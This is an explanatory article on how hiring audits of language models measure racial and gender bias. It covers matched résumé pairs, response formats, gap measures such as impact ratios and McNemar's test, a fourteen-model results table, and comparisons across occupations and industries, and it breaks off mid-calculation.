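# Measuring the size and direction of language-model hiring bias across occupations and industries

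## How a hiring audit of a language model works

A language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of writing to produce text in response to text. Employers use these models to sort job applications. The model receives a job description and an applicant's résumé, and returns a summary, a score or a recommendation. A résumé usually includes a name, and often other hints of the applicant's race, gender or disability. A hiring audit is an experiment that changes such a hint, keeps the rest of the application the same, and checks whether the model's answer changes.

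In a December 2025 survey of human-resources professionals by SHRM, an American professional association, 27% reported AI tools in recruiting (*The State of AI in HR 2026*). The figure covers all kinds of AI, including software that schedules interviews, so the share of employers who let a language model evaluate applicants is probably smaller. Large hiring platforms use language models mainly to screen candidates, summarise their qualifications and draft recommendations, according to *Bias in the Tails* (2026). People often still make the final decision. In a trial with 70,000 applicants for customer-service jobs, a voice agent conducted many of the interviews and human recruiters decided whom to hire (*Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?*, Chicago Booth Review, 2026).

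### The correspondence audit

Researchers used hiring audits to study employers before applying them to language models. Economists wanted to know whether employers treat Black and White applicants differently. Survey data could not settle the question because employers know things about applicants that researchers don't, and those things might explain any difference in outcomes. Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) avoided this problem in *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* by inventing the applicants.

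Between July 2001 and May 2002, researchers sent 4,870 fictitious résumés in response to more than 1,300 newspaper advertisements in Boston and Chicago for jobs in sales, administrative support, clerical work and customer service. Most employers received two stronger and two weaker résumés. Within each pair, the researchers randomly gave one résumé a distinctively African-American name, such as Lakisha Washington or Jamal Jones, and the other a distinctively White name, such as Emily Walsh or Greg Baker. They then counted callbacks, meaning phone or email invitations to an interview.

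Résumés with White names received callbacks 9.65% of the time, compared with 6.45% for résumés with African-American names, a gap of 3.20 percentage points and a ratio of 1.50. An applicant with a White name had to send about 10 résumés to get one callback, and an applicant with an African-American name about 15. Eight more years of experience would have raised the callback rate by about as much as a White name did. Better credentials did not close the gap. The rates for White and African-American names were 10.79% and 6.70% among the stronger résumés, and 8.50% and 6.19% among the weaker ones.

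About 83% of employers called nobody back, about 8.4% favoured the White names, and 3.5% favoured the African-American names. The gap is therefore visible only when the results are combined across many employers, not from a single advertisement.

In this kind of experiment, called a correspondence audit, researchers submit matched applications that differ only in a signal of group membership, then compare the responses. The outcome measure is crude. Bertrand and Mullainathan point out that a callback is not a job offer, that newspaper advertisements are only one route to a job, and that they varied names rather than race itself, so an employer who did not infer race from a name could not have responded to it.

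### From employers to models

The four résumés sent to each employer differed from one another, because a recruiter would notice the same résumé under two names. Random assignment made the two groups of résumés alike on average, which allowed a fair comparison, but the differences between individual résumés added noise.

The problem of detection largely disappears with a language model. The researcher takes a résumé and a job description, copies the résumé, and changes the name or a line of experience in the copy. The two versions form a matched pair, identical except for the detail that signals the applicant's group. Each version goes into the same prompt, the text that tells the model what to do. The researcher records the two answers, repeats the procedure with many résumés, vacancies and names, and compares the groups.

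*Computer says 'no'* (Lippens, 2023) was an early application of the method to ChatGPT. Lippens took 1,920 vacancies from the Flemish public employment agency and attached 18 CVs to each, one for every combination of nine ethnic identities and two genders, for a total of 34,560 applications. The model scored each application from 1 to 100 on how likely it would be to invite the candidate. Each application was a separate query with no memory of the earlier ones, so Lippens could reuse the same CV and change only the name. The run took about eight hours, while Bertrand and Mullainathan had needed most of a year for a seventh as many applications.

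An audit can also use real applications. Gaebler, Goel and colleagues, in *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, obtained applications for teaching posts in a large Texas school district and kept the 801 that included both a résumé and a video interview. Their prompt contained the job requirements, the résumé, a transcript of the interview, and a request for a written summary followed by ratings from 1 to 5, the last of which was an overall hiring recommendation. They made eight versions of each application, one for each combination of four races and two genders, by replacing the name, pronouns and titles such as "Ms." They also replaced the applicant's college with one of three large Texas universities, chosen at random, because a women's college or a historically Black college might have conflicted with the new name.

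Bertrand and Mullainathan's callbacks came from real employers with real vacancies, whereas in a model audit the researcher chooses the model and writes the prompt. Gaebler and colleagues, for example, knew of no algorithm that the Texas district itself used to evaluate applicants. A gap found in a model audit is specific to the model and prompt tested, and it is evidence about an employer only to the extent that the employer's own system resembles that set-up.

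### One teaching job, four response formats

Suppose a school advertises for a science teacher, and one applicant has a biology degree, a teaching certificate and four years in a public school. A researcher makes two versions of the applicant's résumé that are identical except for the name, which is Emily Walsh in version A and Lakisha Washington in version B. The researcher can present these versions to a model in four ways.

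| Format | What one prompt contains | What the model returns |
|---|---|---|
| Direct scoring | The job description and one version | A number, for example from 1 to 5 |
| Yes-or-no callback | The job description and one version | "Yes" or "no" |
| Pairwise choice | The job description and both versions | The preferred candidate, or a tie if the prompt allows one |
| Ranking of a batch | The job description and several résumés from different groups | An ordered list |

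Direct scoring picks up the finest differences, such as an average of 4.4 for version A and 4.3 for version B over many runs. Separate scores for each criterion can also show which criteria account for the difference. *FAIRE* (Wen, Patil and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for racial and gender bias in résumé evaluation, collected separate ratings on five dimensions, including relevance to the role and cultural fit.

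A difference in scores does not show whether anyone would miss out on an interview. That depends on the employer's cut-off, and a score can change a lot without crossing it. *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) tested the same résumés in several formats. For a software job, removing three required qualifications lowered the average score given by the model MiniMax-M3 from 72.0 to 59.5, but in the yes-or-no format the same model still shortlisted every version. Scores from different models are also not on the same scale. The cut-off that best reproduced each model's own shortlisting ranged from 53 to 73 out of 100.

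The yes-or-no format records a decision and comes closest to the original callback. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) instructed 14 models to act as a hiring manager and answer in one word whether the candidate should advance to a phone screen. Each model received 24,024 pairs of profiles that differed only in the name. Only pairs with different answers give information about the gap. GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, gave different answers in 1,396 pairs, under 6% of the total. The White name got the yes in 953 of them and the Black name in 443.

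This format needs many pairs, and it can't reveal a preference when the model advances everyone. In *Beyond the Name* (Chen and Xiao, 2026), most of the nine models tested shortlisted every candidate. A model that shortlists both science teachers may be treating them equally, or it may have a preference that would matter if the school had room for fewer interviews.

Pairwise choice can reveal such a preference. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) holds that an unbiased model, when it has to choose between two equally good candidates, should pick each group about half the time. However, the two teachers' résumés are the same, so the correct answer is a tie, and a prompt that forbids ties makes the model choose one of them anyway.

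Chen and Xiao tested how allowing ties changes an audit's result by comparing résumés that contained a paragraph about community involvement and interests with copies that lacked it. When the models could not declare a tie, their choices gave a selection-rate ratio of 0.39 against an Anglo comparator, which looks like severe discrimination. When ties were allowed, seven of the nine models declared one in at least 94% of pairs, and the apparent gap vanished. Forced choices can also reflect an order effect, in which a model prefers a candidate because of their position in the prompt.

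A side-by-side comparison also reveals the purpose of the test. When Lippens gave ChatGPT two nearly identical CVs to compare directly, it pointed out the difference in ethnic background and refused a request to judge on that basis. One way to avoid both problems is to score each résumé in a separate prompt and compare the scores afterwards, as *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening* (2026) does.

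*Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* (2026) adds a ranking task to its scoring test because ranking resembles real recruitment, in which several people compete for one place. The model ranks three freelancers for the same project. Wen and colleagues used batches of five résumés, one for each racial group, and batches of two for gender. They built the résumés in each batch from different originals so that the model would not receive identical profiles.

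Because of that choice, Emily Walsh's rival among the science teachers has a different career, so a single ranking cannot show whether the name or the career decided the order. Averaging over many batches can separate the two, provided that no group systematically gets the better résumés. Even then, an average rank shows only which group tends to come out ahead, not by how much, because first and second place may be close or far apart. Each batch also has a fixed number of places, so one group cannot rise without another falling.

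### How an application signals a group

Audits most often use a name as the signal because it is short and leaves the qualifications unchanged. Bertrand and Mullainathan considered using membership of a minority organisation instead, but decided against it because an affiliation may convey more than race. A name may also suggest social class, and people may not recognise the race it is meant to signal. Bertrand and Mullainathan drew their names from Massachusetts birth records and then asked 30 people in Chicago about each one. They dropped Maurice and Jerome, which are statistically distinctive, because many people did not recognise them as African-American.

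Stating group membership explicitly removes the guesswork. Audits for disability bias need some statement or affiliation, because first names don't indicate disability. But a bare statement may look out of place in a résumé and draw attention.

Group-related activities fall between the two. In one edit, Wen and colleagues changed a line about supporting students in STEM (science, technology, engineering and mathematics) to "supporting Black students in STEM fields", with parallel versions for the other groups. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (Tan, Khoo and colleagues, 2026) used résumés without names and placed the signal in languages, clubs, volunteering and hobbies. Résumés for Tamil women listed teaching classical Indian dance or cooking for food drives at a temple, while those for Caucasian men listed captaining a rugby team or following ice hockey.

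Edits like these change what the applicant has done as well as the group the applicant seems to belong to. This is a serious problem when the job is teaching, because teaching dance to young girls is experience with children and following ice hockey is not. If the scores differ, the model may have responded to the group or to the activity, and the experiment cannot separate the two effects unless the activities are equally relevant to the job.

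The model also has to be able to identify an applicant's group from the cues it is given. Gaebler and colleagues tested this by asking the models to state the race and gender of their synthetic applicants, and in most cases the answers matched the intended group more than 90% of the time. Chen and Xiao varied the strength of the cues. Every model identified the group every time when the cues were explicit, but with the faintest cues the rate ranged from 8.6% to 69% across models. An audit that uses faint cues may therefore find no bias only because the model did not identify the group.

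Even when a name clearly signals a group, an audit that finds no effect can still miss bias. Gaebler and colleagues imagine a system that deletes names and pronouns before it evaluates applicants. An audit that swaps names would correctly find that names have no effect, but the system could still penalise a group based on hints elsewhere in the application.

### Occupation, industry and position

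An occupation is the kind of work a person does, an industry is the employer's line of business, and a position is a single vacancy. A secretary in a hospital and a secretary in a bank have the same occupation but work in different industries.

Bertrand and Mullainathan sorted their vacancies into six occupations, such as sales representatives and clerical workers, and separately, where they could identify the employer, into six industries, such as manufacturing and finance. White names had the advantage in every category except the transportation and communication industry, and the differences between categories were small enough to be due to chance. Audits of language models often mix occupations and industries. For example, the ten categories used by Wen and colleagues include the occupations Teacher and Chef alongside Healthcare and Agriculture, industries that employ people in many occupations.

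### Where a model's preferences come from

A language model acquires its behaviour in two stages. In pre-training, it learns to predict text from an enormous collection of writing and picks up the associations between groups and jobs in that writing. Post-training then turns it into an assistant that follows instructions and human preferences. Gaebler and colleagues consider post-training essential for preventing overt discrimination, but warn that it may introduce biases that are hard to predict. Gao and colleagues suggest that post-training is why the newer models in their audit no longer favour White names, unlike the 2023 model.

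Evidence on human hiring is therefore a poor guide to what any given model will do. An audit has to establish how large the gap is and whom it favours for each model and each occupation. The harder question is then whether the gap is unfair.

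## How the size and direction of a gap are computed

Once a model has responded to every matched pair, the researcher summarizes thousands of scores or decisions in a few numbers. The same result can look serious or trivial depending on the measure used.

### Five measures of one result

A and B are the two groups. For each group, m is the average score and r is the selection rate, the share of the group's applications that go forward. The standard deviation of the scores, s, is roughly the typical distance between one application's score and the average.

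| Measure | Formula | Value if the groups fare equally |
|---|---|---|
| Score gap | m(A) − m(B) | 0 |
| Selection-rate gap, in percentage points | 100 × (r(A) − r(B)) | 0 |
| Impact ratio | r(B) ÷ r(A), where A has the higher rate | 1 |
| Log ratio of selection rates | ln(r(A) ÷ r(B)), where ln is the natural logarithm | 0 |
| Standardised difference | (m(A) − m(B)) ÷ s | 0 |

The meaning of a gap's sign depends on the order of subtraction, which varies between studies. Gao and colleagues subtract the Black callback rate from the White one, so a positive gap means White names were favoured. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) uses White applicants as the baseline for each minority group, so a positive gap means the minority group was favoured.

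The impact ratio divides the lower rate by the higher one, so it doesn't show which group is favored. The log ratio, the natural log of group A's rate divided by group B's, shows the direction by its sign and has the same magnitude for equal gaps in either direction. It is +0.69 if A advances twice as often as B, and −0.69 if B advances twice as often as A.

Suppose a model scores 1,000 résumés for the science-teacher post on a 100-point scale, each once under the name Emily Walsh (version A) and once under Lakisha Washington (version B). Version A averages 71 and version B averages 70. The scores in each version follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5. The score gap is therefore 1 point, and the standardised difference is 1 ÷ 5 = 0.2. The difference in how many résumés from each version pass also depends on where the school sets its cut-off.

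| | Cut-off at 65 | Cut-off at 80 |
|---|---|---|
| Version A advanced | 885 of 1,000 | 36 of 1,000 |
| Version B advanced | 841 of 1,000 | 23 of 1,000 |
| Selection-rate gap | 4.4 points | 1.3 points |
| Impact ratio | 0.95 | 0.64 |
| Log ratio | 0.05 | 0.45 |

Both columns use the same model and the same scores. The gap in percentage points is more than three times as large under the lenient cut-off as under the strict one. But the impact ratio is much worse under the strict cut-off, where Lakisha Washington gets over a third fewer interviews than Emily Walsh.

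A ratio also changes when the researcher counts rejections instead of selections. A blog post from IPMA-HR, a professional association for public-sector personnel staff, gives the example of a firm that lays off its workers and then rehires 80% of the older workers and 90% of the younger workers. The ratio of the rehiring rates is 0.89, which looks like a small gap. But 20% of the older workers and 10% of the younger workers were not rehired, a ratio of 0.50 when the younger workers' rate is divided by the older workers' rate.

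### Why a gap in points needs the spread

The effect of the invented model's one-point gap depends on how spread out its scores are. With a cut-off of 71, half of the version A résumés advance. If the standard deviation is 5, 42% of the version B résumés advance. If it is 1, only 16% do, because nearly all the scores are within a couple of points of one another and a single point moves a résumé past many others. If it is 20, 48% do, so the name makes little difference.

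The standardised difference, which takes this into account, is 1.0 in the narrow case, 0.2 in the middle one and 0.05 in the wide one. Murphy and Jacobs, in *Using effect size measures to reform the determination of adverse impact*, argue that American employment litigation should rely more on measures of this kind. Psychologists conventionally call 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Those labels are only a rough guide in hiring. The difference in the invented data is "small", but one candidate still gets a third fewer interviews because of it when the cut-off is strict.

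The spread of scores depends on the set of résumés as well as the model. A pool of very similar applicants will produce a narrower spread than a mixed one, and so a larger standardised difference for the same gap in points. Researchers also have to say which spread they used. Dividing the gap by the standard deviation of the differences within pairs usually gives a larger number than dividing it by the standard deviation of the scores, because the two versions of one résumé tend to get similar scores.

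A gap of a fraction of a point can affect who advances. In *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models*, An, Huang and colleagues (2024) had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 score about 361,000 invented résumés for 20 entry-level positions on a scale from 0 to 100. Black men scored 0.303 points lower than White men with similar qualifications. At a cut-off of 80, which about 35% of all résumés reached, Black men were 1.4 percentage points less likely than White men to advance. White women scored only 0.223 points higher than White men but were 1.4 percentage points more likely to advance, so score gaps don't convert into selection gaps at a fixed rate.

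The model's most common scores were multiples of five, which helps to explain this. An average loss of 0.3 points among Black men could therefore mean that about one in 16 lost five points, rather than that each lost 0.3. Some of those who lost five points would have fallen below the cut-off.

A tiny gap in points can also come from a model that barely separates candidates. If a model gives every applicant nearly the same score, the group averages will be nearly equal, even if the model could show a bias when judging applicants properly. Chen and Xiao calculated that any ethnic effect common to their models was smaller than 0.13 points out of 100, but the models' scores for all candidates were also close together. Webster (2025), in *Fairness Is Not Enough*, audited eight AI platforms and found that several that looked relatively unbiased could not tell relevant from irrelevant experience.

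Averages can hide a difference in spread. *Local Law 144* (Filippi, Zannone and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of two groups that both average 50, one with scores bunched around 50 and the other with scores spread widely. A low cut-off rejects more of the widely spread group and a high cut-off rejects more of the bunched group, but the ratio of the averages is 1 in both cases.

New York City's law on automated hiring tools requires employers who use them to obtain a yearly bias audit. The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *NYC Rules Amendment for Automated Employment Decisionmaking Tools* (2023) requires auditors of a scoring tool to compute the share of each group that scores above the median of the whole sample, then divide each share by the highest one. The result is an impact ratio that uses the sample median as the cut-off. Filippi and colleagues tested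 this method on 77,460 candidates from a recruitment company whose real cut-off was 50 out of 100. In four of the 20 combinations of scoring model and protected attribute that they checked, the median and the real cut-off produced ratios on opposite sides of 0.8, which American regulators commonly use as a warning line. In three of those four, only the real cut-off revealed a disparity.

### The choice of baseline

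A gap is the difference between two scores. Suppose the science teacher's original résumé scored 74, and the edited versions scored 71 for Emily Walsh and 70 for Lakisha Washington. Subtracting the original score gives −3 and −4. These differences measure the effect of editing, which may include the effects of a clumsy inserted line or a lost detail as well as the new name. The gap between the groups is (−3) − (−4) = 1, and the original score cancels out.

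A researcher who reported only the −4 would conclude that the model penalises Lakisha Washington by four points, even though Emily Walsh's score also fell by three. The original résumé is not a neutral baseline either, because a real person's résumé contains its own hints of race and gender. Gaps measured against the original can be much larger than gaps between groups. In the benchmark by Wen and colleagues, Llama 3.3 70B scored the edited résumés of all five racial groups 0.26 to 0.36 points below the originals, while the groups differed from one another by 0.10 at most.

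Comparing two edited versions is sound only if both groups get the same underlying applications. Vohra and Ravikiran caught themselves breaking this rule in a side experiment. When they reworded their instructions, Black names appeared to lose 0.32 points on a five-point scale. But the Black names were attached to weaker applications, which had averaged 2.96 under the original wording, against 3.39 for the others. On applications shared by both groups, the difference shrank to 0.01.

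With more than two groups, the impact ratio depends on which group is the baseline. In *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions*, Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues (2025) had several models score about 10,000 real pairings of candidates and jobs, and counted a candidate as selected if the score reached the model's median. GPT-4o selected 76.6% of Asian candidates, 68.5% of White candidates and 65.9% of Black candidates. The rule uses the most-selected group, here Asian candidates, as the baseline, so the impact ratio for Black candidates is 0.86. With White candidates as the baseline, it would be 0.96.

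Unlike ratios from a matched-pair audit, these ratios also compare different people with different careers, so they may reflect differences in qualifications as well as any difference in treatment. The researchers work for Eightfold, a company whose own hiring model did better in the comparison.

### From pairs to a test: Gao, Jiang and Yan

Gao and colleagues' audit of 14 models shows the whole calculation on real data. They took 6,006 American advertisements for entry-level jobs, chosen to match the large firms in an earlier field experiment on human employers. They made four matched pairs of profiles for each advertisement, or 24,024 pairs per model.

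For GPT-3.5-turbo, 953 pairs favoured the White name and 443 the Black name. The other pairs, with equal answers, drop out of the subtraction, as writing out the two callback rates shows:

White rate = (pairs with two yeses + 953) ÷ 24,024

Black rate = (pairs with two yeses + 443) ÷ 24,024

White rate − Black rate = (953 − 443) ÷ 24,024 = 0.0212, or 2.12 percentage points

Pairs with equal answers still count in the denominator, which makes the gap smaller. The White name won 68% of the pairs with different answers, so looking only at those pairs makes the preference seem much stronger than the 2.12-point gap across all applicants. Both figures are correct, but the 68% leaves out the cases in which the name didn't change the outcome.

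McNemar's test uses the same two counts to check whether the imbalance could be luck. If the model had no preference between the groups, each pair with different answers would be like the toss of a fair coin, and the 1,396 such pairs would split into about 698 on each side. Write b for the pairs that favour the White name and c for those that favour the Black name. The version of the test that Gao and colleagues use is:

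χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² ÷ (b + c) = (510 − 1)² ÷ 1,396 = 185.6

If there were no preference, this number would exceed 3.84 only about 5% of the time, so a value of 185.6 practically rules out chance. Subtracting 1 is a "continuity correction", which makes the test less likely to report a preference. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, advise against it because it makes the test miss real differences in samples of up to 100 pairs. This sample is so large that omitting the correction only raises the result to 186.3.

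A large χ² is strong evidence that a gap exists, but it does not mean that the gap is large. The two are easy to confuse because lawyers and their experts often express a test result in "standard deviations". On that scale, GPT-3.5-turbo's result is nearly 14 standard deviations from an even split. IPMA-HR warns readers not to mistake such a figure for a standardised difference, which does not grow with the number of applicants.

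McNemar's test also treats all the pairs as independent, although each advertisement contributed four pairs and one that leads the model to err on one pair may do so on another. Gao and colleagues therefore computed their confidence intervals with a bootstrap. They drew 6,006 advertisements at random from their sample, allowing repeats, recomputed the gap, and did this 2,000 times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval, which for GPT-3.5-turbo runs from 1.82 to 2.43 points.

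### Results for the fourteen models

Testing many models raises the risk of a false alarm. If none of the 14 had any preference and the tests were independent, there would still be about an even chance that at least one gap passed the usual 5% threshold. A Bonferroni correction lowers this risk by dividing the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.05 ÷ 14 = 0.0036 for race and 0.05 ÷ 13 = 0.0038 for gender. In the table, positive numbers favour White or male names and negative numbers favour Black or female names. A dagger marks a gap whose interval excludes zero but which is not significant after the correction.

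| Model | White − Black, in points (95% interval) | Male − female, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | +2.12 (+1.82 to +2.43) | +1.92 (+1.71 to +2.13) |
| GPT-5.4-mini | −0.14 (−0.48 to +0.21) | +0.11 (−0.14 to +0.35) |
| GPT-oss-120b | −0.16 (−0.61 to +0.27) | −0.68 (−0.93 to −0.43) |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.16 (−0.40 to +0.07) | −0.53 (−0.72 to −0.34) |
| Claude 3 Haiku | −0.35 (−0.73 to +0.02) | −5.80 (−6.12 to −5.48) |
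| Gemini-2.5-flash | −0.37 (−0.73 to −0.01)† | −0.03 (−0.29 to +0.22) |
| Grok-4.1-fast | −0.40 (−0.75 to −0.07)† | no result |
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.61 (−0.87 to −0.35) | −1.85 (−2.04 to −1.65) |
| Gemma-4-31B | −0.67 (−0.87 to −0.47) | −0.18 (−0.34 to −0.03)† |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.70 (−0.94 to −0.44) | −0.41 (−0.59 to −0.23) |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −1.04 (−1.42 to −0.66) | −2.12 (−2.41 to −1.82) |
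| Qwen3.5-397B | −1.04 (−1.32 to −0.73) | −0.63 (−0.85 to −0.42) |
| GLM-5.1 | −1.60 (−1.91 to −1.29) | −0.67 (−0.91 to −0.43) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −3.01 (−3.50 to −2.51) | −0.84 (−1.18 to −0.52) |

GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, is the only model that clearly favours White names and the only one that clearly favours men. Of the 13 later models, seven favour Black names after the correction and the other six show no reliable racial gap. Nine of the 12 later models with gender results favour women, and the other three show no reliable gap.

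Gao and colleagues point out that GPT-3.5-turbo's racial gap is larger than the 1.6 points that the earlier field experiment found among human employers, but this holds only in percentage points. GPT-3.5-turbo accepted about 91% of all profiles, so its impact ratio for Black names is about 0.98. Human employers call back a far smaller share of applicants. *Perceived warmth and competence predict callback rates* (Gallo, Hausladen and colleagues, 2024) pooled eight North American experiments and found a ratio of 0.80 for Black names. If one counts rejections instead, GPT-3.5-turbo rejected Black names about a quarter more often than White ones.

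Claude 3 Haiku favored women by 5.80 percentage points, the largest gap in the table by either measure. Because the model advanced only about a quarter of the profiles, that gap corresponds to an impact ratio of about 0.79 for men.

A model with a gap near zero can still treat names differently. GPT-oss-120b gave the two names in a pair different answers in 2,803 cases, about 12% of the total and twice as often as GPT-3.5-turbo. These cases split almost evenly between the two directions, 1,382 to 1,421, so they nearly cancel out in the average, but they still affect individual applicants.

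### How far the change of direction can be trusted

Gao and colleagues interpret the table as a change between model generations. They think the 2023 model reproduced the preferences in its training text, and later post-training pushed models the other way. The post-training explanation fits the results of *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities* (Gaebler, Goel and colleagues, 2025), which found that models slightly favoured women and non-White applicants for teaching posts. Gaebler and colleagues also suspect that post-training is the cause.

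The first half is much weaker because it depends on one model. An and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 scored women 0.45 points higher than men, and their 2025 summary for VoxDev, *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases*, identifies the model as GPT-3.5 Turbo. Gao and colleagues found that GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men. The two teams used different résumés and prompts, and An's team asked for a score while Gao's asked for a yes or no. At least for gender, the direction of the 2023 model's gap may depend as much on the experiment as on the model's age.

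Gao and colleagues also report that models that favour Black names tend to favour women, and suggest that something in post-training causes both. Across the 13 models with both results, the correlation between the two gaps is about 0.3, but it is close to zero without GPT-3.5-turbo. The model with the strongest preference for women, Claude 3 Haiku, has no reliable racial gap, and the model with the strongest preference for Black names, Llama-3.1-8B, has only a modest gender gap.

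The models differ in size as well as age. Two Llama models from the same year have racial gaps of −3.01 and −0.16 points, and the first is about a ninth the size of the second. OpenAI's models, from oldest to newest, have gaps of +2.12, −0.61 and −0.14 points. This would fit a gradual move towards neutrality, but the last two are "mini" models, so size may also have affected their gaps.

Vohra and Ravikiran's audit of five models, most of them newer, also suggests that gaps are small. In hiring, they report an advantage for Black applicants of 0.047 points on a five-point scale, or 0.04 standard deviations, and a callback gap of −0.2 percentage points, with an interval from −0.5 to +0.2. None of their 36 planned comparisons across hiring, lending and medical triage was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

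Gao and colleagues tested only entry-level jobs and gave every model the same prompt, which limits what the table can show. The advertisement in that prompt listed the firm, job title, place and date but did not describe the work. Real advertisements contain much more text. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) found that inclusive language in an advertisement could lead models to favour non-White candidates, while language about cultural fit could put those candidates at a disadvantage.

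The researchers also switched off the step-by-step reasoning that some newer models can do before they answer, which an employer might leave on. When Vohra and Ravikiran switched it on for two models, the small advantage for Black applicants in the ratings shrank. In Gao and colleagues' study, GPT-oss-120b advanced 13% of the profiles in the race experiment and 45% in the gender experiment, although the prompt and the advertisements were the same. Gao and colleagues do not explain the difference in their paper.

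The table has one row per model and no breakdown by occupation. If a model favoured women by two points for nursing posts and men by two points for engineering posts, and the sample contained equal numbers of both, its gender gap in this table would be zero.

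## What a valid comparison between occupations requires

A separate gap for each occupation would reveal opposite preferences like these, but the gaps are harder to compare than to compute. Matching makes the two groups alike only within an occupation. Engineers and nurses still have different résumés and answer different advertisements, and either difference, or chance, can change the size of a gap even if the model treats the groups the same way in every occupation.

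### What else changes with the occupation

A scale's upper limit can make the same bias look smaller in occupations where scores are high. Suppose a model scores applications from 0 to 10 and adds one point for a man's name, whatever the job. If every engineering application scores 7 with a woman's name, it scores 8 with a man's name, and the gap is 1. If half of the teaching applications score 9 with a woman's name and half score 10, a man's name raises the 9s to 10 but can't raise the 10s, so the average gap is 0.5.

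The base selection rate, the share of applicants who normally advance, has a similar effect. In the next invented example, a man's name raises the score by 0.2 standard deviations in every occupation, and only the cut-off differs.

| Occupation | Women advanced | Men advanced | Gap in points | Impact ratio for women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teaching | 90% | 93.1% | 3.1 | 0.97 |
| Healthcare | 50% | 57.9% | 7.9 | 0.86 |
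| Engineering | 10% | 14.0% | 4.0 | 0.72 |

Bias looks worst in healthcare when measured in percentage points and worst in engineering when measured by the impact ratio, but a man's name gives about the same advantage in all three fields when measured by odds. The odds are the share of candidates who advance divided by the share who do not, and the men's odds are 1.4 to 1.5 times the women's in each row.

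In *A Discrimination Report Card*, Kline, Rose and Walters (2024) ranked 97 large American employers by their treatment of Black applicants. They used the log ratio of the contact rates rather than the gap in percentage points, which is automatically smaller at a firm that contacts few applicants. Ratios become unreliable when contacts are rare, so the study left out eleven firms that contacted fewer than 3% of applicants or had fewer than 40 sampled jobs.

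Résumé quality can also affect the size of the measured bias. In Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment, White names had an advantage of 4.09 points among the stronger résumés and 2.31 points among the weaker ones. If an auditor happened to collect strong résumés for nursing and weak ones for teaching, a difference caused by résumé quality would look like a difference between the occupations.

Differences in the wording of job descriptions can affect comparisons between occupations. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* found that language about inclusion and language about cultural fit could push models in opposite directions. If hospitals use more inclusion language and engineering firms use more cultural-fit language, the gaps will differ even if the model responds to each phrase the same way in both occupations.

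An auditor can reduce these differences by using one template for all the job advertisements, choosing résumés that score similarly before any group signal is added, and setting each cut-off so that the same share of applicants advances in every occupation. Some difference always remains, because the same résumé cannot be used to apply for both nursing and engineering jobs.

### Occupation, industry or employer

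The result also depends on how the auditor sorts the jobs. Three systems are common, and they put the same person in different places.

| System | What it sorts | Where a hospital's accountant goes |
|---|---|---|
| Résumé-site categories | Résumés, by the site's own labels | "Accountant", "Finance" or "Healthcare", depending on the site |
| Standard Occupational Classification (SOC), a US government system | Jobs, by the kind of work | With accountants in other industries |
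| Industry codes, such as the Standard Industrial Classification (SIC) | Employers, by line of business | With the hospital's nurses and cleaners |

Résumé-site categories are convenient because the résumés come already labelled, but the categories may mix occupations with industries. Auditors can use SOC codes to study occupations and industry codes to study employers. SOC codes also let them look up the share of women in each occupation.

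An experiment on human employers shows how much the choice can matter. For *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, Kline, Rose and Walters (2022) sent more than 83,000 fictitious applications to entry-level vacancies at 108 of the largest American companies between October 2019 and April 2021. They sampled up to 125 vacancies per company, each in a different county, and aimed to send each vacancy four pairs of applications, with one distinctively Black and one distinctively White name in each pair.

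In the experiment by Kline and colleagues, employers contacted 24% of the applicants within 30 days. The main result was that applicants with Black names had a contact rate 2.1 percentage points below that of applicants with White names. Gao and colleagues cite this gap as 1.6 points, which makes GPT-3.5-turbo's gap of 2.12 points look larger than the human one, although the two are about equal.

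The gap varied widely between firms. Excluding sampling error, its standard deviation was 1.9 points, almost as large as the average gap. The estimated average by industry ranged from 4.0 points at car dealers and related services to 0.9 points in engineering services. It was 2.7 points at eating and drinking places, 1.6 in health services and 1.0 at banks. Some of these averages come from very few firms, such as two in engineering services and five in health services. Measuring the gaps as proportions instead of points would have changed the results only moderately, since the two measures had a correlation of about 0.8 across firms.

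Kline and colleagues found that industry accounted for about 58% of the variation between firms in racial gaps and 51% of the variation in gender gaps. When they grouped the same vacancies by SOC code, racial gaps varied about as much between occupations as between industries, with a standard deviation of 1.4 points in both cases. But the variation between occupations disappeared when they separated the effect of the occupation from that of the firm. Occupations had seemed to differ because different firms were advertising different jobs. The experiment covered only entry-level work, so occupation may matter more in the wider labour market.

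For gender, too, the differences between SOC groups were no longer significant once the researchers accounted for the firm. Using a simpler description of the work, however, they found that employers within the same firm tended to favour women for jobs that involve dealing with customers and men for jobs that need manual skills. Splitting jobs into dozens of small categories can hide a trend that a single well-chosen measure reveals.

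An audit of a language model can have the same problem if the prompt names the employer, as Gao and colleagues' prompt did. A model that reacts differently to a hospital's name than to a carmaker's will appear to treat nurses and engineers differently. Removing the employer's name, or using the same set of names for every occupation, avoids this.

### Testing whether two occupations differ

Suppose an audit finds that men score 2.0 points higher than women for engineering posts and 1.0 point higher for teaching posts. Each gap has a standard error of 0.9, which is roughly the typical size of the error due to chance. A gap is significant at the 5% level if it is at least about two standard errors from zero. The engineering gap is significant, at 2.2 standard errors from zero, but the teaching gap, at 1.1, is not.

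An auditor might conclude that the model favours men in engineering but not in teaching. The data do not support this. The difference between the two gaps is 1.0 point, and the chance errors of both gaps contribute to its standard error:

√(0.9² + 0.9²) = 1.27

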